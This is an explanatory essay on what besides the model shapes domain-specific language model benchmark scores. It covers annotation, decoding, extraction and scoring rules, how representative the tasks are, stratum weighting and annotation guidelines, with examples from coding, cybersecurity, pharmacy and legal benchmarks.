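# Threats to the Validity of Domain-Specific Language Model Benchmarks: Annotators, Decoding Settings and Representativeness

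## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Researchers and companies use these scores to compare models and to choose one for a job. A domain-specific benchmark draws its tasks from one field, such as medicine, law, computer security or a specialised branch of programming, and its builders intend the score to show how well a model would do in that field. General tests are a poor substitute for domain-specific ones. *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on code from twelve application areas and found that the models that lead general programming tests did not consistently lead in each area.

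Besides the model, a benchmark score depends on the people who labelled the answers, how the software generated the text, and which tasks and models the testers chose. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same.

### One item on its way to a score

DomainCodeBench, a benchmark built by Zheng and colleagues, contains 2,400 items, each a single question or task. In one item, taken from an open-source program for generating images, the task is to write a function called `forward`. The item includes the function's first line, which fixes its name and inputs, and a plain-English description of what it should do: pick time steps at random, apply some learned conditioning where relevant, and return the loss, a number that measures error. The item also lists the other code the function relies on. The code that the program's developers wrote is included as the reference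 label, the answer that counts as correct.

People make several decisions before any model runs. Zheng and colleagues included deep learning among their twelve domains and judged this program a good source of deep learning tasks. An annotator (a person who writes or assigns labels, or grades answers) wrote the description. The researchers then tried several templates for the prompt, the text that the model receives, and kept the one that gave the best results.

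The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Suppose the code so far ends in `self.` and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the token that starts the right method name, and 0.3 to a token that starts the name of a method that does not exist. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here it picks the right one every time. Sampled decoding draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so it starts the nonexistent name in about three runs in ten. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one wrong token can spoil the rest of the function. The temperature setting controls how random sampled decoding is, and "temperature zero" is another name for greedy decoding. An inference framework, such as vLLM, Ollama or Hugging Face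 transformers, is the software that loads the model and generates text with it.

A model's output is rarely just the answer, so its score also depends on extraction, the step that separates the answer from the rest. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Weaknesses in Neural Code Generation* that the three larger models in their study often added comments and extra functions around the requested code. The researchers removed these additions with standard truncation rules for two of the models and by hand for GPT-4. A rule that cuts in the wrong place can make a correct answer incorrect.

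A benchmark score also depends on the scoring rule. Zheng and colleagues use CodeBLEU, a number between 0 and 1 that combines how closely an answer matches the reference in wording, grammatical structure and data flow. A function that does the job in an unusual way loses points under this rule, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU does not fully capture whether the code runs or passes its tests. The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score. On 115 problems from a general programming benchmark, Lian and colleagues found that GPT-4's code never matched the reference exactly, yet it passed all the tests on about 67 per cent of the problems.

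The last step is averaging. DomainCodeBench has 200 items in each domain, so averaging over items gives the same result as averaging over domains. Few benchmarks are so even. A medical benchmark, for example, might have 1,000 items on cardiology and 50 on rare diseases. A model that got 90 per cent of the first group right and 30 per cent of the second would score 87 per cent averaged over items but 60 per cent averaged over the two fields.

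The code that builds the prompts, collects the answers, extracts the predictions and computes the scores is the evaluation harness.

### The score as a chain of functions

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the whole procedure as one formula:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. D is the dataset of items and their reference labels. P is the prompt specification, which turns the items into text for the model. I is inference, which takes the model m and the prompts and returns raw output. It includes the decoding method, the token limit, any strings that stop generation early, and the inference framework. E extracts an answer from the raw output and scores it. A is the rule for aggregating the item scores, usually an average. S(m) is the score of model m.

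The formula shows where each choice enters, but not how large its effect is. Annotators affect D, and also E if people grade the answers. Decoding settings and software are part of I. Whether the tasks are representative is a question about D, and a similar question applies to which models m the testers included.

Because the functions are nested, their effects are not necessarily additive. For example, an extraction rule that accepts only a single letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question may do no harm when the prompt demands a single letter, but it rejects correct answers when the prompt invites an explanation. Testing the prompt and the extraction rule separately could miss this interaction.

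Berriche and colleagues split P, I, E and A into nine settings that a tester can write down and vary:

- the prompt template and the chat formatting, which belong to P;
- the decoding method, the token limit and the stop strings, which belong to I;
- the extraction rule, the scoring rule and the policy on which items count in the denominator, which belong to E;
- the aggregation rule, which is A.

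A configuration is one complete set of choices of prompt, decoding, inference framework and scoring. None of the nine settings belongs to D. A tester can change the temperature and rerun the benchmark overnight, but finding out what other annotators would have written requires hiring them. This difference in time and money probably explains a good deal about which checks researchers perform.

### Validity and reliability

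Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, define validity as the extent to which an evaluation reflects what people care about. They give an example from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Links between pages are extremely helpful in web search, but several teams that used them to rank results in the early rounds of TREC's web track concluded that links did not help and probably did harm. The teams had worked carefully, but the tasks and the criteria for relevance did not resemble the way people use the web.

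The word "validity" covers several properties, and it helps to keep them apart.

Construct validity is whether a benchmark measures the ability it is said to measure. A medical benchmark has poor construct validity as a test of diagnosis if a model can pick the right option without reading the patient's history.

A comparison between models has internal validity if the difference in their scores comes from the models and not from how they were tested. If one model is allowed to write 4,000 tokens about a contract and another only 200, the gap between their scores may be due to the different limits.

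External validity is whether a result holds for other tasks, domains and models. A model's score on questions about United States federal law may be weak evidence of how well it knows German tenancy law.

A benchmark is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. A benchmark of radiology questions would be unreliable if the same model scored 71 per cent on Monday and 64 per cent on Tuesday with nothing changed.

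Thomas and colleagues point out that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable measure can still be invalid.

Suppose a benchmark has ten items that each ask for the correct dose of a drug. An annotator takes the reference labels from a clinical guideline, but a newer edition has since changed four of the ten doses. Model X has learned the new doses and model Y the old ones, so X scores 6 out of 10 and Y scores 10. If both models give the same answers on every run, repeating the benchmark does not change these scores. A second annotator, working independently from the same old guideline, agrees with the first on all ten labels. The benchmark is perfectly reliable by both measures, yet it ranks Y first, even though Y's four outdated doses make it the more dangerous model.

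Averaging repeated runs would not help either, because this error is the same in every run. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, list "reliability without validity" among the threats that researchers should discuss, and warn that high agreement between annotators, or between models, may only reflect a shared bias. They add that reliability is much easier to measure than validity, and that often the best researchers can do is argue for validity conceptually. Second annotators, agreement statistics and greedy decoding mostly improve or measure reliability rather than validity.

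### The "threats to validity" section

Papers in empirical software engineering, the field behind many programming benchmarks, usually have a section near the end called "Threats to validity". In it the researchers list the ways their conclusions might be wrong and what they did about each, though much of this content is boilerplate. According to Baltes and colleagues, researchers conventionally sort the list by external, internal and construct validity, plus reliability.

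Papers often concede that annotation was subjective and add that the annotators followed guidelines. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) classified faults in model-written code by hand and call the labelling "somewhat subjective". They used a codebook with precise guidelines and held meetings to resolve conflicts, but admit that no set of criteria would remove the subjectivity completely. Lian and colleagues write that manual annotation "might introduce subjective biases", and cite a pilot study, a tutorial and a guideline document for their team of 14. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for code review, also reports how well its annotators agreed. Two annotators labelled independently, a third settled their disagreements, and the agreement was 0.87 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

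Another stock claim is that greedy decoding dealt with randomness, though papers vary in how strongly they put it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SpecEval*, chose greedy decoding "to guarantee the determinism" of their results, although they say so in a separate discussion just before the threats. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor Attention, Small Cache*, used it "to ensure the certainty of the generated code". More recent wording is often more careful. *TrajAudit* (2026) sets the temperature to 0 "to reduce sampling variance", and *IssueLighter* (2026) does so to make outputs "as deterministic as possible". *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) makes the rarer and more exact point that a single greedy answer "captures the modal, not average, behavior" of a model. This concern is separate from randomness, because even a perfectly repeatable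 answer can be untypical of what users get when the software samples.

These papers also acknowledge limited coverage. Zhang and colleagues tested one model with 7 billion parameters, mostly on Python, "limited by our devices". They expect their method to work even better on larger models, because larger models had shown more of the pattern it exploits. Lian and colleagues studied three Python datasets and write that their observations "should theoretically hold true" for other models and programming languages, but acknowledge that they have not checked. Liu and colleagues covered Python and Java tasks from two benchmarks. They offer some evidence that their list of faults is complete, because the last three of the four models they annotated in sequence produced no new type.

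Researchers disagree about which kind of threat randomness in decoding poses. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a threat to internal validity, Liu and colleagues as a threat to construct validity, and Zheng and colleagues as a threat to external validity, while Baltes and colleagues list it under reliability. Reliability seems the most natural category, at least when the question is whether a second run would give the same result.

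The larger problem is that statements such as "Annotation was subjective, but we followed guidelines" name a threat without measuring it. They don't show how many labels a different team would have changed. Even a kappa of 0.87 measures only agreement between annotators, not how many points each model would gain or lose under the second annotator's labels, or whether the ranking would change. Measuring the threat from decoding requires the spread of scores over repeated runs, and measuring the threat from limited coverage requires a result from at least one domain or model outside the original set. Some of these measurements require substantial resources, but others need little more than a rerun.

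A reader can at least learn from a threats section which choices the researchers made. But Baltes and colleagues cite a complaint by Verdecchia and colleagues that these sections too often read as "laundry-lists", and they argue that a generic list leaves reviewers unable to tell which risks applied to the study. They add that researchers say too little for reasons including page limits and the pressure to play down weaknesses. Baltes and colleagues also report that Evertz and colleagues examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering from 2023 and 2024, found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every one, and found that the papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of those pitfalls.

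## Choosing tasks that represent the domain

No benchmark can contain every task in a field, so its builders choose a sample, and the way they choose it limits what anyone can conclude from the score. Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer the questions that doctors and nurses send to its pharmacy. A careful builder would take these steps:

1. State the claim that the score has to support, for example that the model answers nine in ten of the pharmacy's questions correctly.
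2. Define the population of real tasks, here every question that reaches the pharmacy in a year.
3. Find a list of that population to draw from, such as the pharmacy's log of enquiries. Statisticians call this list a sampling frame.
4. Divide the list into strata, which are groups of similar tasks such as questions about adults and questions about children, and draw tasks at random from each.
5. Choose the weight of each stratum in the overall score.

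Any of these steps can go wrong. A claim such as "the model is good at pharmacy" is too vague to show which tasks belong in the benchmark. Last year's questions may not resemble next year's if the hospital opens a cancer ward. The log may leave out questions people asked by telephone, which may be the urgent ones. A builder who picks questions by hand will probably favour interesting ones over routine ones. Weights that suit this hospital may produce misleading scores for another that treats more children.

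### Defining what the benchmark measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark papers, provides the broadest evidence on what benchmark builders do. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. One reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. A second reviewer did the same for 46 of the papers, and the average agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate at 0.524, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialised venues, so it may describe medical or legal benchmarks less well than general ones.

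Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested. About 41 per cent of all the papers therefore had a widely accepted definition. "Legal reasoning", for example, could mean spotting the legal issues in a client's story or applying a statute to a set of facts. The builder has to decide which meaning to use before anyone can judge whether a task belongs in the benchmark.

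Benchmark developers who cannot show that their tasks represent a domain can limit their claims to the tasks they tested. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 workplace tasks for AI agents, includes tasks from finance, industry, healthcare and public administration. Its documentation states that the tasks are not a statistically representative sample of work in organisations, and that the industry results hold only within the task set. This is defensible, but a hospital manager wants to know how well agents perform on work outside the task set.

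### Finding a list of real tasks

Most fields have no list of their tasks, so benchmark builders need another way to choose them. Zheng and colleagues chose the domains for DomainCodeBench, a benchmark of 2,400 programming tasks, by looking at what people write online. They collected posts from January 2020 to June 2024 from technology news sites, developer forums and blogs, including TechCrunch, Hacker News and Stack Overflow. They then ran latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that identifies topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. They ranked the keywords by frequency and sorted the top 200 by hand into 12 application domains, including blockchain, robotics, web development and enterprise software. For each domain, they looked up the common frameworks and platforms, searched GitHub for projects that use them, and ranked the projects by how many users had starred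 them. They took 200 tasks from each domain.

This is more systematic than using the builders' hunches, but it measures how often people write about a field, which can be very different from how often they work in it. People post about things that are new, controversial or hard to get working. A developer may maintain a payroll system for years without posting about it, while a cryptocurrency crash can fill a news site for a week. DomainCodeBench gives blockchain and web development 200 tasks each, although far more developers almost certainly work on websites. Ranking by stars adds another bias, because companies keep much of their code private.

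Research papers have a similar weakness as a source. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *DSL-Bench* to test models on domain-specific languages, programming languages made for one field, such as Verilog for hardware design. They sorted 13,045 papers into topics, arrived at 18 domains, and chose one language for each. The number of papers about a field reflects what interests researchers, who may neglect routine work as much as bloggers do. Zhou and colleagues also required that software could check the answers, so fields where checking is difficult were less likely to be included.

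Records of real work are a better source where they exist. *TerminalWorld* (2026) takes its 1,530 tasks from real operations in the terminal, where developers type commands. A comparison with Terminal-Bench, an earlier benchmark of 241 tasks, showed that it had very few tasks on managing cloud infrastructure and some other everyday work. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for searching benchmarks, draws 50 of its test queries from an analysis of how people use a language model and looks for benchmark items that match each one. But usage records only contain tasks that people already give to a model. If doctors do not trust a model with children's doses, its logs will contain few questions about them, even if doctors often need the answers.

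### Drawing tasks from the list

Even when builders have a good list, they seldom draw from it at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used random sampling, and 7.0 per cent used it alone. Targeted sampling, in which the builders define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it, was the most common method, at 55.2 per cent. In 46.2 per cent, the builders filtered a larger set by a rule. The figures overlap because many builders combined methods.

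In 12.3 per cent of the papers, benchmark builders took items only from readily available datasets. The review's results section reports that another 27.0 per cent relied partly on such datasets, but a later passage gives 27.0 per cent as the total, so the true total is either 27.0 or 39.3 per cent. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of reusing such material with AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it copes with larger numbers. Professional exams may also differ from practice. An exam question for doctors usually includes all the facts a candidate needs, whereas a real patient may forget to mention a drug.

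A purely random sample of pharmacy questions might contain no poisonings, so a builder who wants twenty may have to deliberately sample more of them. This does no harm as long as the builder knows each task's chance of selection. If the builder draws one in ten questions about children and one in a hundred about adults, each sampled question about children stands for ten real ones and each one about adults for a hundred, and the builder can weight the average accordingly. Statisticians call a design with known, nonzero chances of selection a probability sample. Nobody can make this correction for hand-picked tasks, because their chances of selection are unknown.

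A benchmark built from unrepresentative tasks stays biased however large it is. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with a dataset of conversations in which users graded the models' responses. The experiment oversampled responses that users had rejected and estimated average satisfaction in 63 domains without correcting for the selection. As the samples grew, the estimates became more precise but remained biased, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

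DomainCodeBench also uses hand-picked functions. It keeps only those that are highly specific to the domain, so its web development tasks, for instance, leave out general algorithms and data structures. This is reasonable because general programming benchmarks already test such code. But a working web developer also writes general functions, so the score covers only the specialised part of the job. Someone choosing a coding assistant for a web team would need a benchmark that includes both kinds of code, in roughly the proportions in which the team writes them.

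### How scoring limits the choice of tasks

Covering many fields makes scoring harder. Zheng and colleagues decided against running the models' code because tasks in 15 programming languages need complicated software environments and running all 2,400 would take a lot of computing. They instead used CodeBLEU, which measures how similar an answer is to reference code, but a high similarity does not show that the answer runs. Suppose a thirty-line reference function ends by dividing `total` by `count`, and the model's version is identical except that it divides by `counts`, a variable that does not exist. CodeBLEU gives the model's version a high score because its wording and structure are nearly the same as the reference, but it crashes when run.

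This matters for the main result of DomainCodeBench, though that result is now mostly of historical interest because the ten models tested date from 2024 or earlier. On HumanEval, a general benchmark of 164 short Python problems, GPT-4 led with 83.5 per cent, against 50.6 for DeepSeekCoder-33B. On DomainCodeBench, DeepSeekCoder-33B scored highest in ten of the twelve domains, and GPT-4 led only in games and mobile apps. The change in tasks may not be the only reason the ranking changed, because DomainCodeBench is scored with CodeBLEU, which does not run the code as HumanEval does. GPT-4 may have ranked lower partly because it wrote working code in its own style.

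Comparing domains within DomainCodeBench gives firmer evidence because the scoring rule stays the same. DeepSeekCoder-6.7B and StarCoder2-15B both scored 45.1 per cent on HumanEval. On DomainCodeBench, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B was 7.5 points ahead in mobile apps and 2 points behind in deep learning.

*DSL-Bench* shows that running code can reveal errors that compiling it misses. For each language, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the language's own tools accepted a program, and then whether it did what the task required, for example by simulating a circuit or comparing the results of a database query. Averaged over seven models and 18 languages, the tools accepted 31.37 per cent of the programs, but only 11.64 per cent were correct, so even a benchmark that checked whether code compiles would have overstated success almost threefold.

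Those low rates are weak evidence about the best current models, because Zhou and colleagues tested small open models along with DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7, but not the leading closed models. The differences between languages are more useful here. They accounted for 76.99 per cent of the variation in correctness, while differences between models accounted for 7.86 per cent. The ranking of the models also changed from language to language, with an agreement of 0.426 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking in every language.

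The choice of languages can therefore change the average considerably. For three of the 18 languages, including one for quantum computing, the average rate of correct programs was zero. Leaving those three out would raise the overall average from 11.64 to about 14 per cent.

### Gaps and repetition in cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues sorted questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks into two kinds to examine how much of the field's work the benchmarks cover. Knowledge questions need a single fact, such as the definition of a term. Analytical questions need reasoning about some material, such as rating the severity of a software flaw from its description. Over 95 per cent of the questions were knowledge questions in four of the benchmarks (CyberMetric, MMLU-CS, RedSage-Bench and SecBench), while over 95 per cent were analytical in AthenaBench.

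Four language models sorted a sample of 2,155 questions by majority vote, and all four were also among the models under test, so the figures are estimates. The imbalances are so large that a moderate number of sorting errors would not change the overall result. A security analyst spends much of the day interpreting alerts and reports, and a benchmark made up almost entirely of definitions is a poor test of that skill.

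Benchmarks also cover topics unevenly. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which describes a language model for security work, reports topic counts for common cybersecurity benchmarks. Application security was heavily overrepresented, while security operations, the daily work of monitoring systems and responding to attacks, had too few questions.

Berriche and colleagues also checked whether tasks were redundant. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of ten models on 23 tasks. This method finds a few underlying patterns, called components, that account for most of the variation in the scores. One component accounted for 95.25 per cent of it. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, and that adding tasks to a benchmark therefore provides little new information.

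This conclusion is doubtful. As Berriche and colleagues describe the analysis, the columns of the table were the ten models, and they standardised each column. This analysis measures whether the models do well and badly on the same tasks, which they clearly do. With standardised settings, GPT-5.4 scored 78.5 per cent on CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 5.0 per cent on its task of extracting attack techniques from text, while the much smaller Foundation-Sec scored 56.4 and 1.7 per cent. Ten models with profiles like these will produce one large component because some tasks are harder than others for every model, even if the tasks rank the models differently.

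To show that the tasks are redundant, the analysis would have to treat the tasks as the variables. Even then, the result would depend on the range of models, because a dominant factor of this kind often reflects model size, as Kearns (2025) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The 95.25 per cent is therefore weak grounds for dropping tasks from a benchmark.

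### Comparing benchmarks with professional work

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between benchmarks and real jobs. It covers 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks step by step in software such as a web browser. The researchers used a language model to match the benchmark tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

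The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of American jobs. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88 per cent of management work and 70 per cent of legal work is digital, yet management made up 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples and law 0.3 per cent. They attribute this to builders' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check. Benchmarks with more tasks did not always cover a wider range of occupations. WorkArena's 16,833 tasks spanned 26.1 per cent of the occupational groups, while GDPval's 220 spanned 47.8 per cent.

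Coverage can also be thin within a single occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has 114 items relevant to economists' work, but they cover only two of the ten relevant activities in O\*NET. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks by O\*NET's 41 broader activities and found none for 17 activities, all of them physical or managerial. It found only two for "developing objectives and strategies", one of which is an American bar exam.

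That last match shows how loose such a mapping can be, since a bar exam has some connection with strategy but few people would use it to choose a chief executive. Wang and colleagues distinguish relevance from representativeness because a task can belong to an occupation and still leave out the context and complexity of the real job.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) warns that some of O\*NET's task lists may be out of date, because jobs change and new ones appear. Employment figures are more useful for spotting neglected fields than for designing a benchmark within one field. For example, the share of all workers who are lawyers doesn't show how lawyers divide their time between contracts, litigation and other work, which the builder of a legal benchmark needs to know.

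### Choosing the weights

The weights given to strata can determine which model ranks first. Suppose the pharmacy benchmark has two strata, questions about adults and questions about children. Model A answers 80 per cent of the adult questions and 50 per cent of the child questions correctly, while Model B scores 70 and 65 per cent. A model's overall score is the sum of its two stratum scores, each multiplied by that stratum's weight.

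| Weight for adults / children | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 71 | 68.5 |
| 60 / 40 | 68 | 68 |
| 40 / 60 | 62 | 67 |

Models A and B tie when 60 per cent of a hospital's questions concern adults and 40 per cent concern children. A hospital where 70 per cent of the questions concern adults should prefer model A, and one where 60 per cent concern children should prefer model B. The two hospitals could run the same benchmark and correctly choose different models.

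On DomainCodeBench's game development tasks, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B scored 38.68 for the Unity engine and 24.89 for Unreal, while StarCoder2-7B scored 34.85 and 40.84. For a studio that uses both engines, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B has the higher weighted average only if Unity makes up more than about 81 per cent of the work.

Builders often weight every stratum or every task equally, but neither rule may match the work that users do. The pool of available tasks in *DSL-Bench* ranges from 25 for a language used in scientific computing to 33,008 for one that describes molecules. Zhou and colleagues mainly report averages that give each language equal weight, so that the large pools do not dominate. When they weighted by the number of tasks evaluated, the average rate of correct programs fell from 11.64 to 8.10 per cent. Weighting languages equally keeps the result from depending on how many tasks happened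 to be collected for each one, but it assumes that each language matters equally to the user.

Frequency is only one possible basis for weighting tasks. GDPval concentrates on economically valuable work, while *JobBench* (2026) builds on surveys of which tasks workers would like to delegate. The pharmacy might give children's doses extra weight because a mistake could do more harm. Data can show how common a task is, but deciding how much it matters is partly a value judgement. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a study of benchmark designs, similarly argues that the choice of tasks helps to define what counts as an improvement in a model.

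Reporting the score for each stratum lets readers make this judgement themselves. The two hospitals can each apply their own weights to the same pair of scores. It also exposes weaknesses that an average would hide, such as model A's 50 per cent on questions about children. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), a statistics paper, explains that a tester who knows the mixture of tasks in advance can estimate the weighted score directly. If others will want to reweight the results, the tester needs a reliable estimate for each stratum, which generally takes more data.

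Small strata are a problem for that reason. With 25 tasks, one answer moves the score by 4 points, so a gap between two models may reflect only a couple of questions. Dividing the benchmark more finely makes this worse, but broad strata can hide differences like the one between Unity and Unreal. Readers also need to know their own mix of work, which many organisations have never counted. Weights cannot make up for a missing stratum. If the pharmacy benchmark had no questions about children, a children's hospital could not tell from the adult scores which model to buy.

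## Writing annotation guidelines and having experts label

After the builders of a benchmark choose its tasks, people have to decide which answers are right. For example, the builder of a pharmacy benchmark might collect answers from several models and ask pharmacists to mark each one safe or unsafe. Two pharmacists working separately will sometimes label the same answer differently. Builders usually try to reduce such disagreement with an annotation guideline, a document that defines the labels and gives rules for difficult cases. How much a guideline helps depends on why the pharmacists disagree.

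### Why annotators disagree

A pharmacist judging whether answers are safe may make a careless mistake, such as reading 5 milligrams as 50. A newly qualified pharmacist may not know that two drugs interact. A question may leave out the patient's age, so the dose in the answer suits an adult but would harm a child. If nobody has defined "safe", one pharmacist may pass an answer that gives the right dose without a warning about side effects, and another may fail it. Even experienced pharmacists who read the question carefully and use the same definition may disagree about whether a frail patient should take the drug at all.

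Guidelines help most when annotators lack a definition. For example, one sentence on whether a missing warning makes an answer unsafe can settle dozens of cases. Guidelines do little to prevent careless mistakes, which a second annotator is more likely to catch, and a few pages of rules cannot replace years of training. If a question leaves out the patient's age, the benchmark builder should fix or drop the question. When experienced pharmacists disagree about treatment, a guideline can make them all give the same label, but it won't resolve their disagreement.

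Ambiguous items are common in some benchmarks. In CoNaLa, a collection of short Python questions from programming forums, Lian and colleagues found that an inaccurate prompt led all three of their larger models to fail in 26.84 per cent of cases. One prompt was for code to "zip" (pair up the contents of) two tables of numbers, but it left unclear whether to pair single numbers or whole rows. The reference code pairs single numbers, while GPT-4 worked with whole rows, which was a reasonable reading.

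Guidelines can also cause disagreement. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025), a survey of benchmark flaws, notes that annotators may disagree "in spite of (or because of)" guidelines and training. It lists bias from annotators' backgrounds and personal traits as a separate problem.

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, describe a disagreement caused by the annotation guideline. Annotators sorted payments into 31 categories, and one payment went to a business called Leisure Tea House. The guideline included beverages under "Food & Dining" and venues such as bars and card rooms under "Culture & Leisure". Three annotators chose "Food & Dining" and two chose "Culture & Leisure", and all five had followed the guideline. A rule about tea houses would make them unanimous, but the right category depends on how the payment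 company uses the labels.

The causes of disagreement between annotators are hard to separate. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed an emotion, judged someone's behaviour or evaluated a thing. Two students labelled each talk as part of a semester-long class, and their agreement was not high. The students were inexperienced and were not native speakers of English, but the categories are also easy to confuse. A more experienced linguist labelled 440 sentences to serve as the standard. Since only one took part, nobody knows whether a second would have agreed, or how much of the students' disagreement came from inexperience.

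### From draft to final labels

A good first draft of annotation guidelines defines general terms by criteria that annotators can check. Lian and colleagues' annotators labelled a prompt "too complex" if it needed repeated reading, involved several intertwined steps, required specialist knowledge or had convoluted sentences. These criteria are easier to apply than the word "complex" alone, though whether a prompt needs rereading still depends on the reader.

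The draft then needs a pilot, in which several annotators label the same small set of items. Ke and colleagues had all ten annotators label about 50 items from each dataset. They collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers, and revised the guideline before the main labelling began. A pilot of this size mainly reveals common problems. If a kind of difficult case occurs in one item in a hundred, a random sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none.

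Builders should therefore expect to revise the guideline later as well. Lian and colleagues drafted six categories of weakness from a pilot of 33 cases and added three more during the main labelling. After each addition, some of the items already labelled may belong in the new category. Zheng and colleagues, in their analysis of why models fail on DomainCodeBench, relabelled all the outputs whenever they added a category. This is laborious, but without it the meaning of a label can depend on when an annotator assigned it.

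Annotators should train with the revised guideline, preferably on items that will not appear in the benchmark. Recording which rule led to each label during the main labelling helps the builder find the labels to correct if a rule later turns out to be bad. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually do not record this. Recording the rule takes more time, however, and annotators may choose the label first and then look for a rule to justify it.

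### Independent labels and second looks

Papers often use "cross-validation" to mean that a second annotator labels or checks each item, though labelling and checking are quite different safeguards. In statistics, the term means splitting a dataset into parts, fitting a model on all but one, testing it on the part left out, and repeating this until each part has served as the test.

For DomainCodeBench, Zheng and colleagues employed five annotators, each with more than five years of programming experience, and assigned two to every task. One wrote the description of the function, and the other reviewed it for correctness and completeness. If they disagreed, a third annotator mediated. This design is common and probably catches many plain mistakes. But the reviewer has seen the first annotator's text, and people tend to stay close to a judgement they have already seen, which psychologists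 call anchoring. A reviewer may accept a description that leaves out a condition they would have mentioned if writing from scratch.

The effect on the labels can be large. Suppose a first annotator gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no labels wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of these mistakes and changes no correct labels. The two then disagree on 5 per cent of items, and 5 per cent of the final labels are wrong.

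Now suppose that the second annotator labels every item without seeing the first label, and also gets 10 per cent wrong, independently of the first. The two disagree on 18 per cent of items. If an adjudicator settles all of those correctly, only the 1 per cent of items that both annotators got wrong remain as errors. Compared with review, independent labelling produces more than three times as much disagreement but a fifth of the errors. A low rate of disagreement between an annotator and a reviewer is therefore poor evidence of quality.

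The assumption that a reviewer misses half the mistakes is only for illustration. A team could estimate its own miss rate by having the second annotator label a sample of items without seeing the first annotator's labels, then comparing these blind labels with the ordinary reviews.

Independent labelling is awkward when the label is a paragraph of text, because two people will rarely write the same description. Instead, a second annotator can read the description without the code and say what the function should return for a few inputs. Wrong answers would reveal details missing from the description.

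In Lian and colleagues' study, two people independently labelled each of 3,125 pairs of prompts and model-written code, then met face to face to agree on a label where they differed. Such meetings can correct slips quickly, but they can also favour the more senior person, and this team included both assistant professors and undergraduates. A third expert who sees both labels without the annotators' names would avoid that problem but add some work. Whichever method a team uses, it should keep the labels from before adjudication, because the final labels don't show where the annotators disagreed.

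### Legal experts and the EU AI Act

Experts may still disagree widely after careful preparation. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge whether an AI system complies with the European Union's AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Six people with legal training, including two qualified attorneys and one law student, scored the excerpts from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high), with three people scoring each excerpt.

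The annotators first attended a training session on the Act. Their instructions were to study it for an hour, spend about 20 minutes on each excerpt, and explain every score in writing. At that rate, the 360 scores would have taken 120 hours, which helps explain why few benchmarks have three experts score every item.

Agreement was 0.651 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and think it probably reflects the subjectivity of legal judgement. Part of the disagreement looks more like a difference in strictness. One annotator tended to score low (a bias of −0.917 points) and another high (+0.600), and without these two alpha would have been 0.786. Dropping the most unusual annotators after seeing the results will usually raise agreement, so Marino and colleagues were right to keep all the scores. But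 the written instructions gave only a short phrase for each point on the scale, and a sample excerpt for each point might have brought the strict and lenient annotators closer together.

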